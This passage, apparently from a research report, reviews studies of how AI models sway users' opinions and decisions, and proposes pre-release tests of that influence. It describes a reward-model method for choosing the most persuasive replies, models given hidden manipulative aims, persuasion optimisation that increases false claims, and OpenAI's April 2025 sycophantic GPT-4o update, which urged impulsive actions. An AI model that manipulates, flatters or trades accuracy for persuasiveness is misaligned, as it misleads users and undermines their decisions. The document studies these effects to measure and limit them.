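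Personalisation had the smallest effect. The researchers tried putting participants' opinions and reasons in the prompt, training models on conversations that included personal information, and using that information to choose between replies. None of these added more than a point.

### How a reward model picks persuasive replies

During ordinary post-training, a reward model predicts which reply a human rater would prefer. The researchers built one that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. It works in four steps:

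1. Thousands of people talk with a persuasive model and rate their agreement before and after. The researchers collected 56,283 such conversations.
2. The researchers train a copy of GPT-4o to predict the change in opinion from the conversation up to a given point.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model writes 12 or 20 candidate replies each time the user sends a message.
4. The reward model scores the candidates, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

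For example, a user might say that a new tram line would cost too much. The candidate replies are general praise for trams, a comparison with the cost of widening the road, and a question about what she would rather spend the money on. If the reward model predicts gains of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 points respectively, she sees the comparison. This method doesn't retrain the persuading model, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

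A standard result about the largest of several random draws gives a rough idea of what the gain depends on:

gain per reply ≈ r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects on opinion, and r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, m depends only on the number of candidates and is about 1.6 for 12 and 1.9 for 20. Suppose s is 0.5 points and r is 0.4. Choosing the best of 12 candidates then gains about 0.33 points per reply, or 2.3 points over seven replies if the gains add up. Writing 20 candidates instead of 12 raises the gain by only about 15%, while halving s cuts the gain in half.

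The method did less for commercial models. The researchers suggest this may be because those models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. With the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, the effect on opinion rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All the candidate replies in a conversation came from the same prompt, so a system that could also switch between strategies might gain more.

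The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Some of those conversations may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, in which case the model had little to learn from them.

### The cost in accuracy

The reward model's scores depend on the predicted change in opinion, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a claim is true. To measure accuracy, the researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

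Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the open models, the reward model cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With the newer GPT-4o, the prompt for facts and evidence cut it from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, prompt and training should have been most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained about 22 claims each, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

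False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the models made false claims because they were pressed for more and more facts and ran out of accurate ones. Making a model more persuasive also doesn't have to make it less accurate. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points without making the models less persuasive. The reward model caused no detectable loss of accuracy in commercial models, though it also did little to make them more persuasive.

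### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in that comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used five newer models (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the older GPT-4o. All six had the same instructions to persuade with information, and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best. The researchers therefore used it for their donation experiment, so they can't say whether the other models would have raised less money. The share of claims that were accurate was higher for some models than for the human persuaders, and far lower for others.

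Models may differ less in their effect on what users do than in their effect on users' opinions. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models had similar effects on petition signing, and larger changes in opinion did not reliably lead to more signatures. How much a model changes opinions may therefore be a poor predictor of how often people will do what it suggests.

Newer models have also superseded Claude Opus 4.6 and the other five, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The findings on post-training and prompting should last longer, because developers still use both to shape their models.

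### Influence without a recommendation

A model can also influence a decision without taking a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Each participant advised on three dilemmas, with AI involved only in the second. There, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the researchers had drawn from the same three models. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about what matters to them in life.

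Participants who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to their ties and duties to others. The shift ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations across models and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. Because the comparison group also read AI-written considerations, the shift must have come from something about the conversation. Participants' advice also kept some words and ideas from their conversations.

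A model that only helps the employee list the pros and cons of resigning could still bias the list. If four of its messages discuss her career and one discusses the colleagues she would leave short-staffed, she may resign even though no one advised her to. The effect could matter even if it fades within an hour, because some people send their resignation letter immediately.

The three models shifted people's values in similar directions and by similar amounts. Their replies differed in length, but length did not predict the shift. However, the study split only 200 people into four groups, so a comparison between two models has a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations and could have missed a fairly large difference.

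In the experiment, participants' perceptions did not differ between the three providers, and people who thought better of their model did not shift more. This limited evidence doesn't rule out an effect of brand, because the study couldn't test what happens when people trust one provider's model more than another's. But it fits with the earlier finding that labelling a reply as human or AI changed how much people trusted it without detectably changing its influence. To test brands directly, researchers could show people identical replies under different companies' names.

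### Habits that models share

Models may have similar effects because they behave similarly. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) collected 1,280 personal situations from Reddit and compared the replies that readers had favoured with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used another model to sort the replies into five types. Reassuring replies comfort the user while respecting her judgment, challenging replies confront her constructively, and practical replies stick to procedure. The other two types are comfort that encourages an unrealistic view and harshness that offers no way forward.

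Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies were reassuring, depending on the model, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an effective number of types:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of replies of type i. The score is 1 if every reply is of the same type and 5 if all five types are equally common. People scored 3.87 and the models between 1.01 and 1.45. People scored higher whichever model sorted the replies, though the size of the gap varied.

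The habit of reassuring users seems to come largely from post-training. Kumar and colleagues examined OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Reassuring replies made up 27% of the total before post-training, 70% after the model had learned from example conversations, and 74% in the final version. Competing companies' models may become similar if their developers use similar methods and their raters have similar tastes.

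A model can reassure a user without agreeing with her. But a user who needs a firm challenge will rarely get one from any of these models, so switching assistants wouldn't help her much.

Picking the best of several candidate replies might not help either. Kumar and colleagues took six replies from OLMo for each situation that called for a challenge. At least one of the six was a constructive challenge in only 8% of cases, so a reward model would usually have had none to select.

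Training OLMo to imitate the human replies made its advice more varied but worse. Many of its challenges became harsh and cynical, and experienced advice-givers ranked each imitating model above the original only about a quarter of the time. A better method first used the model's own replies, selected with human examples as a guide, to teach it which approach suited a situation. It then rewarded the model for the quality of its advice. Raters expected this version to help more in the long term than the original, but they also thought it more likely to do harm. The raters were predicting what would help a stranger, and nobody acted on the advice.

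Models also share a habit of offering solutions too soon. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 as advisers to someone who has just learned that a relative has dementia. All four were wordy, wrote more than the person they were advising and started solving the problem before exploring it. The study detected no difference between the models in how well they calmed the person down.

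A language model played the people seeking help, using seven characters with set personalities, and another model judged the conversations. A real person in distress might stop replying after the second long message, or might find the length comforting. With so few characters, the study could also have missed differences between the models.

Still, a model that doesn't ask about a user's circumstances can't fit its advice to them, which could make the user less likely to act on it. If an employee has a sick parent to support and doesn't mention it, the model may suggest something she can't do. A model that asked two questions first might lead more people to act on its advice, even with shorter replies, but none of these studies tested that.

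Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and most of the models that Fonseca and colleagues tested. The newer versions may have different habits, but a developer would have to check.

### When instructions to persuade made no difference

Not every study finds that a persuasive prompt makes a model more influential. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK research topics such as immigration and climate change. In the first trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, and this held for each of the three chatbots.

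A further trial tested three versions of GPT-4o with 1,711 people. One was instructed to support whatever the user already believed, another was instructed to argue for a side chosen at random, and the third had no special instructions. The versions did not detectably differ in how they changed people's belief in true and false statements. The estimated difference was close to zero and fairly precise, which is better evidence that the instructions made little difference than a null result from a small study would be.

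Participants in the *Science* experiments had a different task, which may explain why the results seem to contradict this. People who are looking something up ask their own questions and can ignore an argument that doesn't answer them. In the *Science* experiments, each conversation was about a single opinion, and the model had up to ten turns to change it.

The measure may also have missed some influence. The persuasive model argued for one side with some participants and for the other side with others, so if it moved both groups, the changes could largely cancel out in the average. The same could happen if the sycophantic model strengthened correct beliefs in some people and mistaken ones in others. The trial is therefore good evidence that these instructions did not make people worse informed on average, but weaker evidence that they influenced nobody.

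The models in this trial are also old, and most of the participants' questions had answers they could find elsewhere. Whether the employee will regret leaving is a different kind of question, because she can't look up the answer as she can her notice period.

### Told to persuade or asked for advice

Most of the evidence on differences between models comes from models instructed to persuade. Such a model is given a side to argue and can leave out everything that counts against it. A model asked for advice has to choose what to recommend, may present both sides, and may go along with the user's own plan, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in the donation experiment.

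A model's persuasiveness when told to persuade may therefore be a poor predictor of its influence as an adviser. Suppose one model argues very well but drops its advice as soon as the employee says she has made up her mind. Another argues less well but calmly repeats that she should find a new job first. The second model might keep more people from resigning too early, even though the first would win a persuasion contest.

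Assigning models a position also removes what may be the largest difference between them, which is the advice they would otherwise give. If one model tends to tell unhappy employees to leave and another tells them to stay, their users could make very different decisions even if both models are equally persuasive. The pension experiment shows this on a small scale, since people took more or less risk depending on which model's portfolio they had seen.

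There is very little data on how models compare when people ask them for advice. Rahman and colleagues compared three models that had not been told to persuade, but measured values rather than decisions. Studies by Kumar and colleagues and by Fonseca and colleagues examined what models wrote, not what people did next. The UK trial of personal advice asked people what they had done, but it compared different instructions to GPT-4o rather than different companies' models. We therefore can't yet tell from published research whether an employee who asks one of today's assistants about resigning is more likely to resign than an employee who asks another.

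## How a model's influence could be measured before release

A developer could fill part of this gap by testing each new model against the one it will replace. The test below is a proposal, though most of its steps have precedents in published experiments:

1. The developer chooses common advice questions about health, work, money and relationships. Each participant picks one that applies to them and describes their situation.
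2. Participants record what they intend to do and how sure they are. The employee might say she is 80% likely to resign this month.
3. A computer randomly assigns each person to the old model, the new model or a control conversation about a hobby. Nobody learns which model they are using.
4. Experts who don't know which model wrote the advice grade it as good or bad for that person.
5. Participants make a small choice that has real consequences.
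6. Two to three weeks later, they report what they have done about the problem.
7. For each model, the developer reports how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice.

Recording intentions first lets the developer tell plans that the model changed from plans that it only endorsed.

The control group receives no advice, so the developer needs something else to compare its actions with. Both models could write a recommendation for every participant from the description in step 1, and the developer could keep these hidden. If 50% of the people who talked to the new model took the action in its hidden recommendation for them, compared with 30% of the control group, the conversation added 20 percentage points. The developer should use the hidden recommendation for both groups, even when the model gave different advice in the conversation.

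Experts may recognise a model's style or warm to it, so they should see a plain summary of the recommendation instead of the reply. Software could do some of the grading. For the UK trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors grade sample replies, then trained a small model on the grades. The model distinguished clearly safe from clearly harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but matched the exact grade on a five-level scale only 70% of the time. It also graded harm, so it might miss bad advice that isn't obviously harmful, such as telling the employee to stay in a job she should leave.

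For step 5, a developer could adapt the tasks in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance task, participants could invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In the health task, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. A career version could offer the employee a choice between £5 and a voucher for a CV review.

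Those results also show why testing a model on only one topic or in only one country isn't enough. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and differences were significant in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the gap between topics.

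Step 7 is hard because current models rarely give bad advice. If experts graded a tenth of the advice as bad, a group of 1,700 people would include only 170 who had received bad advice. The test could then reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more in how often people followed it. The two models would also give bad advice to different people about different problems, so randomisation would no longer make the people who received it comparable. Planting bad advice about someone's marriage would be unethical, but a developer could add a low-stakes quiz in which both models give the same wrong answers.

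### Separating content from manner

To find out whether a difference in uptake comes from the recommendations or from how the models present them, the developer can write each model's recommendation in both styles. In this invented example, the figures are the share of people who follow the advice:

| | Old model's style | New model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's recommendation | 60% | 66% |
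| New model's recommendation | 65% | 71% |

Here the new style adds 6 points whichever recommendation people get, and the new recommendation adds 5 points in either style.

A language model could do the rewriting, using examples of each style, and people could then check that the recommendation hadn't changed. The model should rewrite all four versions, including those already in the right style, so that the comparison isn't partly between edited and unedited text.

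The developer also has to decide whether reasons and figures count as content or manner. Suppose the new model's advice to the employee includes how long job searches take and the old model's doesn't. Holding only the recommended action constant would test the combined effect of reasons, figures, tone and layout, while also holding the factual claims constant would narrow the test to tone and layout.

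Rewriting works for a single reply but not for a conversation, because each message in a conversation depends on the user's last one. For conversations, the developer could put the same recommendation in both models' system prompts. Telling the models never to abandon the recommendation would hide any difference in how easily they drop it when the user objects, so the developer might run the test with and without that instruction.

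*REL-A.I.*, the trivia game in which players see only the opening of a reply, was an early test of how a model's manner alone affects reliance. Zhou and colleagues had each player use several AI agents in one sitting, then compared how much the same person relied on each agent. Because this comparison isn't affected by some players being more trusting than others, each experiment needed only 50 people. In one experiment, two agents expressed the same confidence, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.7%, and players rated the agent that used them as warmer and more competent.

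In another experiment, players relied less on answers with moderately confident openings, such as "I believe it's", when the agent was usually very confident than when it was usually unsure. A developer that tests replies one at a time would miss this difference.

Zhou and colleagues urge developers to run such tests before release, and suggest using the phrases their model writes most often. The game is quick and cheap to run, but it can't replace a trial of real advice, because a player can make dozens of choices with two agents while the employee can decide only once whether to resign tomorrow.

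### How many people the test needs

The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates at which people follow each model's advice. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models don't differ. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

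A developer would need about 1,700 people per model to detect a difference as large as the one personal details made in the UK trial (73.6% against 77.7%), but only about 290 per model to tell 70% from 80%. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

The UK trial had fewer than 1,000 people at follow-up on each side of its comparison, so its chance of detecting an effect that small was little better than even. Detecting a four-point change in selectivity would take about four times as many people as detecting the same change in overall uptake, even if half of the advice were bad.

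Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller human test. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The test found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those 421 people were split evenly between the two models, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points in a behaviour that half of people show. It is therefore good evidence against a large jump, but it could have missed a rise of five points. The test also used models told to manipulate people rather than models asked for advice.

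Testing every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, would be much harder. A developer would need about 36,000 people to detect a four-point difference between the old model and each of 20 checkpoints. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) paid participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* $12 an hour for a session of about 20 minutes, or about $4 each. At that rate, the conversations would cost about $144,000, before recruitment fees, expert grading and follow-up.

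A large developer could afford that, but it would have to wait weeks for the follow-up while training continued. It would also expect one false alarm in 20 tests even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold would make false alarms rarer but nearly double the number of people needed.

Even one full trial per release would take a lot of work. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, though some are for image or audio models. For most decisions, developers therefore need measures that take less work than a full trial.

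### Counting features

A program can have every checkpoint answer the same thousand advice questions and count the hedges, factual claims, suggestions and compliments in the replies. This takes minutes and needs no participants. Language models can also grade vaguer qualities. In the PRISM-X experiment on personalisation, Kirk and colleagues had a model score replies for sycophancy and specificity. Its scores hardly changed when it graded the same replies again, which shows that the grader is consistent but not that it is accurate.

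The counts reliably detect a change in a model's style, but they don't predict how the change will affect users. In their manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues instructed one version of the model to use manipulative techniques and gave another only a hidden goal. In the public policy task, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such techniques, compared with 8.8% of the second's. But the two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, without a detectable increase in effect.

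Other counts, such as claim density, may work better. Claim density closely tracked how much groups of persuaders changed opinions on average, and developers need averages to compare models. But it may not track what people do, so a rising claim count is a reason to run a human test and can't replace one.

### Simulated users

A developer could also have one language model play the user and another give the advice. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users did, and the strength of the two groups' preferences correlated at 0.98. However, a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models.

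The simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. It picked a participant's favourite model 32% of the time, when a random guess would be right 25% of the time. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users also chose the first model on the list 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while real people showed only a slight preference for the last.

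Simulated users change the conversation as well as the result. They flattered the models much more than people did, and the models' replies to them were more sycophantic. Akbulut and colleagues also found more manipulative techniques in simulated conversations than in real ones. A developer that counts features such as these in simulated conversations may therefore be measuring a style that real users would seldom see.

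*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could simulate single changes of opinion. In the study, 391 people in the UK read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, such as a universal basic income, and rated their views before and after. Six models then simulated each person. When the models were given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant bias in the average final opinion. Without it, all six failed this test. Adding details of the person's age, background and personality did not consistently help.

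Even with the right starting point, simulated people changed their opinions more often than real people, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. This is a serious problem for developers, who would use simulated users mainly to learn which of two replies people find more convincing.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about simulated users. It compared five recent models with a script that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. Of the six, the script ranked first with one ordinary simulated user and second with another. In one case, the script raised a simulated user's agreement with internet censorship to 92%, while GPT-5 left it at about 3%.

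Moore and colleagues built a new simulator that stores a network of related beliefs. It splits each message into separate arguments and adjusts the beliefs that each argument affects before writing a reply. The absurd script came last when tested against this simulator. But the simulator's changes in belief matched those of real people only slightly more accurately than ordinary simulators' did. Ranking an absurd script last is a useful minimum standard, but it doesn't show that a simulator can rank two good advisers.

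The researchers also warn against using simulators as training targets. A model rewarded for moving ordinary simulated users might learn simply to repeat itself.

### Predicting changes of belief

A developer that has real conversations could ask a model to predict how much each one changed the user's mind. Shen and colleagues tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rate their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Each person exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and then rated the statement again.

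GPT-4o had a hidden aim in four of the six versions and a profile of the user in three. Some aims served the user, while others served a company, for example by encouraging dependence on the chatbot. Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief.

The researchers first tried nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. Only an overall persuasiveness score correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, at 0.14. Four language models did better when they read the conversation and the person's first belief rating and then predicted the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

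The predictions were still not much use for individuals. Their root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 20 to 22 points. Without the user's profile, the average miss ranged from 14.3 points for GPT-4o to 16.6 for Llama 3.1. Predicting no change for everyone would have missed by 15.7 points on average, because that is how far people's ratings moved, and only GPT-4o clearly did better. Adding the profile did not consistently help.

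When two models are compared, errors about individuals matter less because many of them cancel out in the average, but systematic errors remain. On average, GPT-4o predicted changes that were 1.3 points too low and Llama predicted changes that were 2.8 points too high, while the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments differed by only 3.5 points in persuasiveness. An error that was the same for both models wouldn't affect the comparison. But a predictor might misjudge an unfamiliar style more than a familiar one, and the study tested predictions only for conversations with GPT-4o. Newer models may predict better than the four tested.

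Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points, almost exactly as much as with GPT-4o. This suggests that the size of the movement isn't specific to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the two models have the same influence. The average ignores direction, so models that pushed people opposite ways could get the same score. With so few people, the experiment could also have failed to detect a difference of about three points.

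These methods predict what users will believe, not what they will do. To predict whether users will act on advice, a developer would have to train a model on conversations whose users later reported their actions. Trials like the one proposed above would supply that data.

### Measures taken during the conversation

Newer research also tracks how opinions change during a conversation. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every reply. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted early and then moved partly back. Some participants discussed decisions of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. This method could show a developer which reply changed a participant's mind, though repeated questions may make people try harder to stay consistent.

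*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of overreliance in how users behave during a conversation. It argues that final outcomes can't show whether a user thought about an answer or accepted it blindly, and that designing an outcome measure for every task is impractical. Such signs would be especially useful for personal advice, which seldom has a verified right answer. Measuring them requires real users, so they suit human trials and monitoring after release better than tests of every checkpoint.

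### Matching the measure to the stage

Google DeepMind already varies its testing by stage. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro says that finishing a training run can trigger automated tests, whose results help decide whether the model needs fuller ones. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its human studies of manipulation as the foundation for how it tests its models for that risk. The schedule below is a proposal for applying a similar approach to everyday advice:

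| Stage | Measure | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Feature counts, simulated users and predicted changes of belief | A sudden change in style |
| A few important checkpoints | About 300 people per model, with an immediate choice | A jump of about 10 points |
| Before a major release | About 1,700 people per model, with expert grading and a follow-up | A change of about 4 points |
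| After release | Surveys of consenting users over several months | Effects of memory and repeated use |

The small human test in the second row would detect a large jump within days because it requires no follow-up. Developers could use the cheap measures to help decide when to run it, for example whenever the number of claims per reply rises by half or simulated users start to abandon their plans more often.

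Before relying on simulated users, the developer should check them against real people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways that earlier studies have done this, including a comparison with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups. The developer should repeat the check for each major model, since a simulator that reacts realistically to one model's style may not react realistically to another's.

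When releasing a new model, a developer could give it to a random sample of users first, then ask consenting users with and without it what they had done about their problems. A developer with millions of users could easily recruit the large sample that makes a trial before release expensive, and could follow people for months instead of weeks. But some harm might already have happened by then, so the developer should still run the trial before release.

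## Whether developers should track influence

These tests cost time and money, so a developer needs a good reason to run them. The case for tracking influence has four premises:

1. Versions of a model differ in influence by amounts that matter.
2. Scores for accuracy and user preference don't reveal those differences.
3. Developers can measure the differences well enough.
4. The results would change a decision about training or release.

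The case needs all four. Even a precise measurement is useless if the developer would release the model whatever it showed.

### Whether versions differ enough to matter

There is good evidence that versions of a model differ in how much they change opinions. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same name differed by 3.5 points, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points. A developer might change post-training or reply length for reasons unrelated to influence.

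There is less evidence on actions. In the UK trial, personal details raised the share of people who reported following advice by about four percentage points. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a 7.5-point gap between the best and worst prompts, but the effects were broadly consistent across models. No published study seems to have compared how often people followed ordinary advice from successive versions of an assistant.

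A change of a few percentage points in the chance that someone acts would hardly matter to any one user, but more than a billion people now use AI. Suppose a million of them ask an assistant this month whether to resign, and 30% would resign after talking to the old version. If the new version raises that to 32%, another 20,000 people resign. If people decide independently, the monthly total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 460. No individual user could detect the update's effect, but it would be more than forty times that standard deviation.

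Friends and relatives also influence such decisions, but some urge people to leave their jobs and others to stay, so much of their influence cancels out. An update affects all of the model's users at once, often in the same direction. That could be good if too few people were leaving bad jobs, so the total alone doesn't show that the update did harm.

### What the usual scores can miss

Developers usually measure accuracy with questions that have known answers, and preference by asking people which reply they like. Neither measures what users do afterwards. The best-known bad update to pass tests like these is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened.

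In the last stage of post-training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score whether a model's replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's rules for model behaviour and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

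An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the employee says she will resign tomorrow, and the model has two candidate replies:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs ratings | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait until you have another offer." | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| "Yes, resign tomorrow." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The main signal alone favours the honest reply, 0.8 to 0.6, while the thumbs ratings favour the agreeable reply, 0.9 to 0.5. The two replies tie when the thumbs ratings have a third of the total weight (0.8 × ⅔ + 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.9 × ⅓), and the agreeable reply wins when they have more. The thumbs ratings can therefore make the model a worse adviser even if they accurately measure what users like.

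Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's chat performance, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. Staff also tried the model, and a small number of users tried it in an experiment that recorded their ratings, preferences and usage. The automated test results were generally good. Some staff testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users liked it.

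None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user experiments look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and describe the known limitations of smaller updates. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

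In the sycophancy episode, OpenAI reported that the model urged impulsive actions, but not whether users took them. The episode shows that a model can satisfy users and pass a wide range of tests while giving bad advice. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' rules, the update went against OpenAI's specification, and the company did not disclose more about its behaviour tests. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the new tests would have caught the problem.

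People in the donation experiment rated the AI adviser far above the human one but gave about as much after talking to either, which is more direct evidence that preference and influence can diverge. Accuracy is no better as a stand-in for influence, because changes that make a model more persuasive often, though not always, make it less accurate. Developers could infer uptake from accuracy and preference if some combination of the two predicted it reliably, but no published study seems to have measured all three across several versions of a model.

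### Whether the measurements are good enough

Developers disagree about whether to test for manipulation before release. OpenAI thinks that many of the risks, such as the use of its models in influence operations, are best handled by monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind runs human trials. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for influence operations, which may leave a pattern across many accounts. It is less convincing for ordinary advice, because a developer can't see from the chat whether a user later acted on it, for example by resigning from a job.

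A trial with about 1,700 people per model could detect a four-point change in uptake, but smaller changes could add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If each of five updates raised uptake by one point, starting from the 73.6% in the UK trial, a trial of that size would detect each step only about one time in ten. A comparison of the fifth update with the original model would detect the five-point total about 93% of the time. Developers should therefore keep an old model as a fixed reference, and test each update as a whole as well as its separate parts.

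Averages can also hide who is most affected. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. If the same is true of advice, an update could have the most influence on the people least able to spot the model's mistakes. A developer would need a larger trial to detect this, because it would have to compare groups within the trial.

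Selectivity is the hardest to measure, because current models rarely give bad advice and experts may disagree about which advice is bad. A developer can therefore measure how much its model influences people more reliably than whether that influence benefits them.

### Whether a result would change a decision

A rise in uptake is not bad in itself. If a model gives good advice, more people should follow it, so selectivity is a better target than low uptake. But selectivity can also mislead, because it leaves out how much advice is good and how much is at stake. More uptake helps users overall if:

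q × Δg × B > (1 − q) × Δb × H

Here q is the share of advice that is good, and Δg and Δb are the increases in how often users follow good and bad advice. B is the average benefit of following good advice, and H is the average harm of following bad advice.

Suppose 95% of a model's advice is good, and an update makes users 3 points more likely to follow good advice and 6 points more likely to follow bad advice. Selectivity falls by 3 points, but out of 1,000 suggestions, users follow 28.5 more good ones and only 3 more bad ones. They gain overall unless following a bad suggestion does more than 9.5 times as much harm as following a good one does good. That is unlikely for advice on the layout of a CV, but quite possible for advice on whether to stop taking a medicine. A developer should therefore set separate limits for different subjects, with the strictest limits where mistakes are hardest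 to undo.

A developer should also set those limits before the test. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 because the user figures looked good, despite a warning from its own staff. A developer with a launch date to meet could easily find reasons to discount a disappointing uptake result. That would be harder if it had agreed in advance that a five-point rise in uptake of bad medical advice would delay the release.

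After a bad result, the developer could still release the update by first giving some reward signals less weight or rewriting the system prompt. If the problem occurred only in medical conversations, the developer could change how the model answers those and release the rest of the update.

### What developers track now

The main safety frameworks address manipulation on a much larger scale than a change in how often people follow career advice. In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion from the list. It is dated 15 April, ten days before OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o.

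Under the second version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

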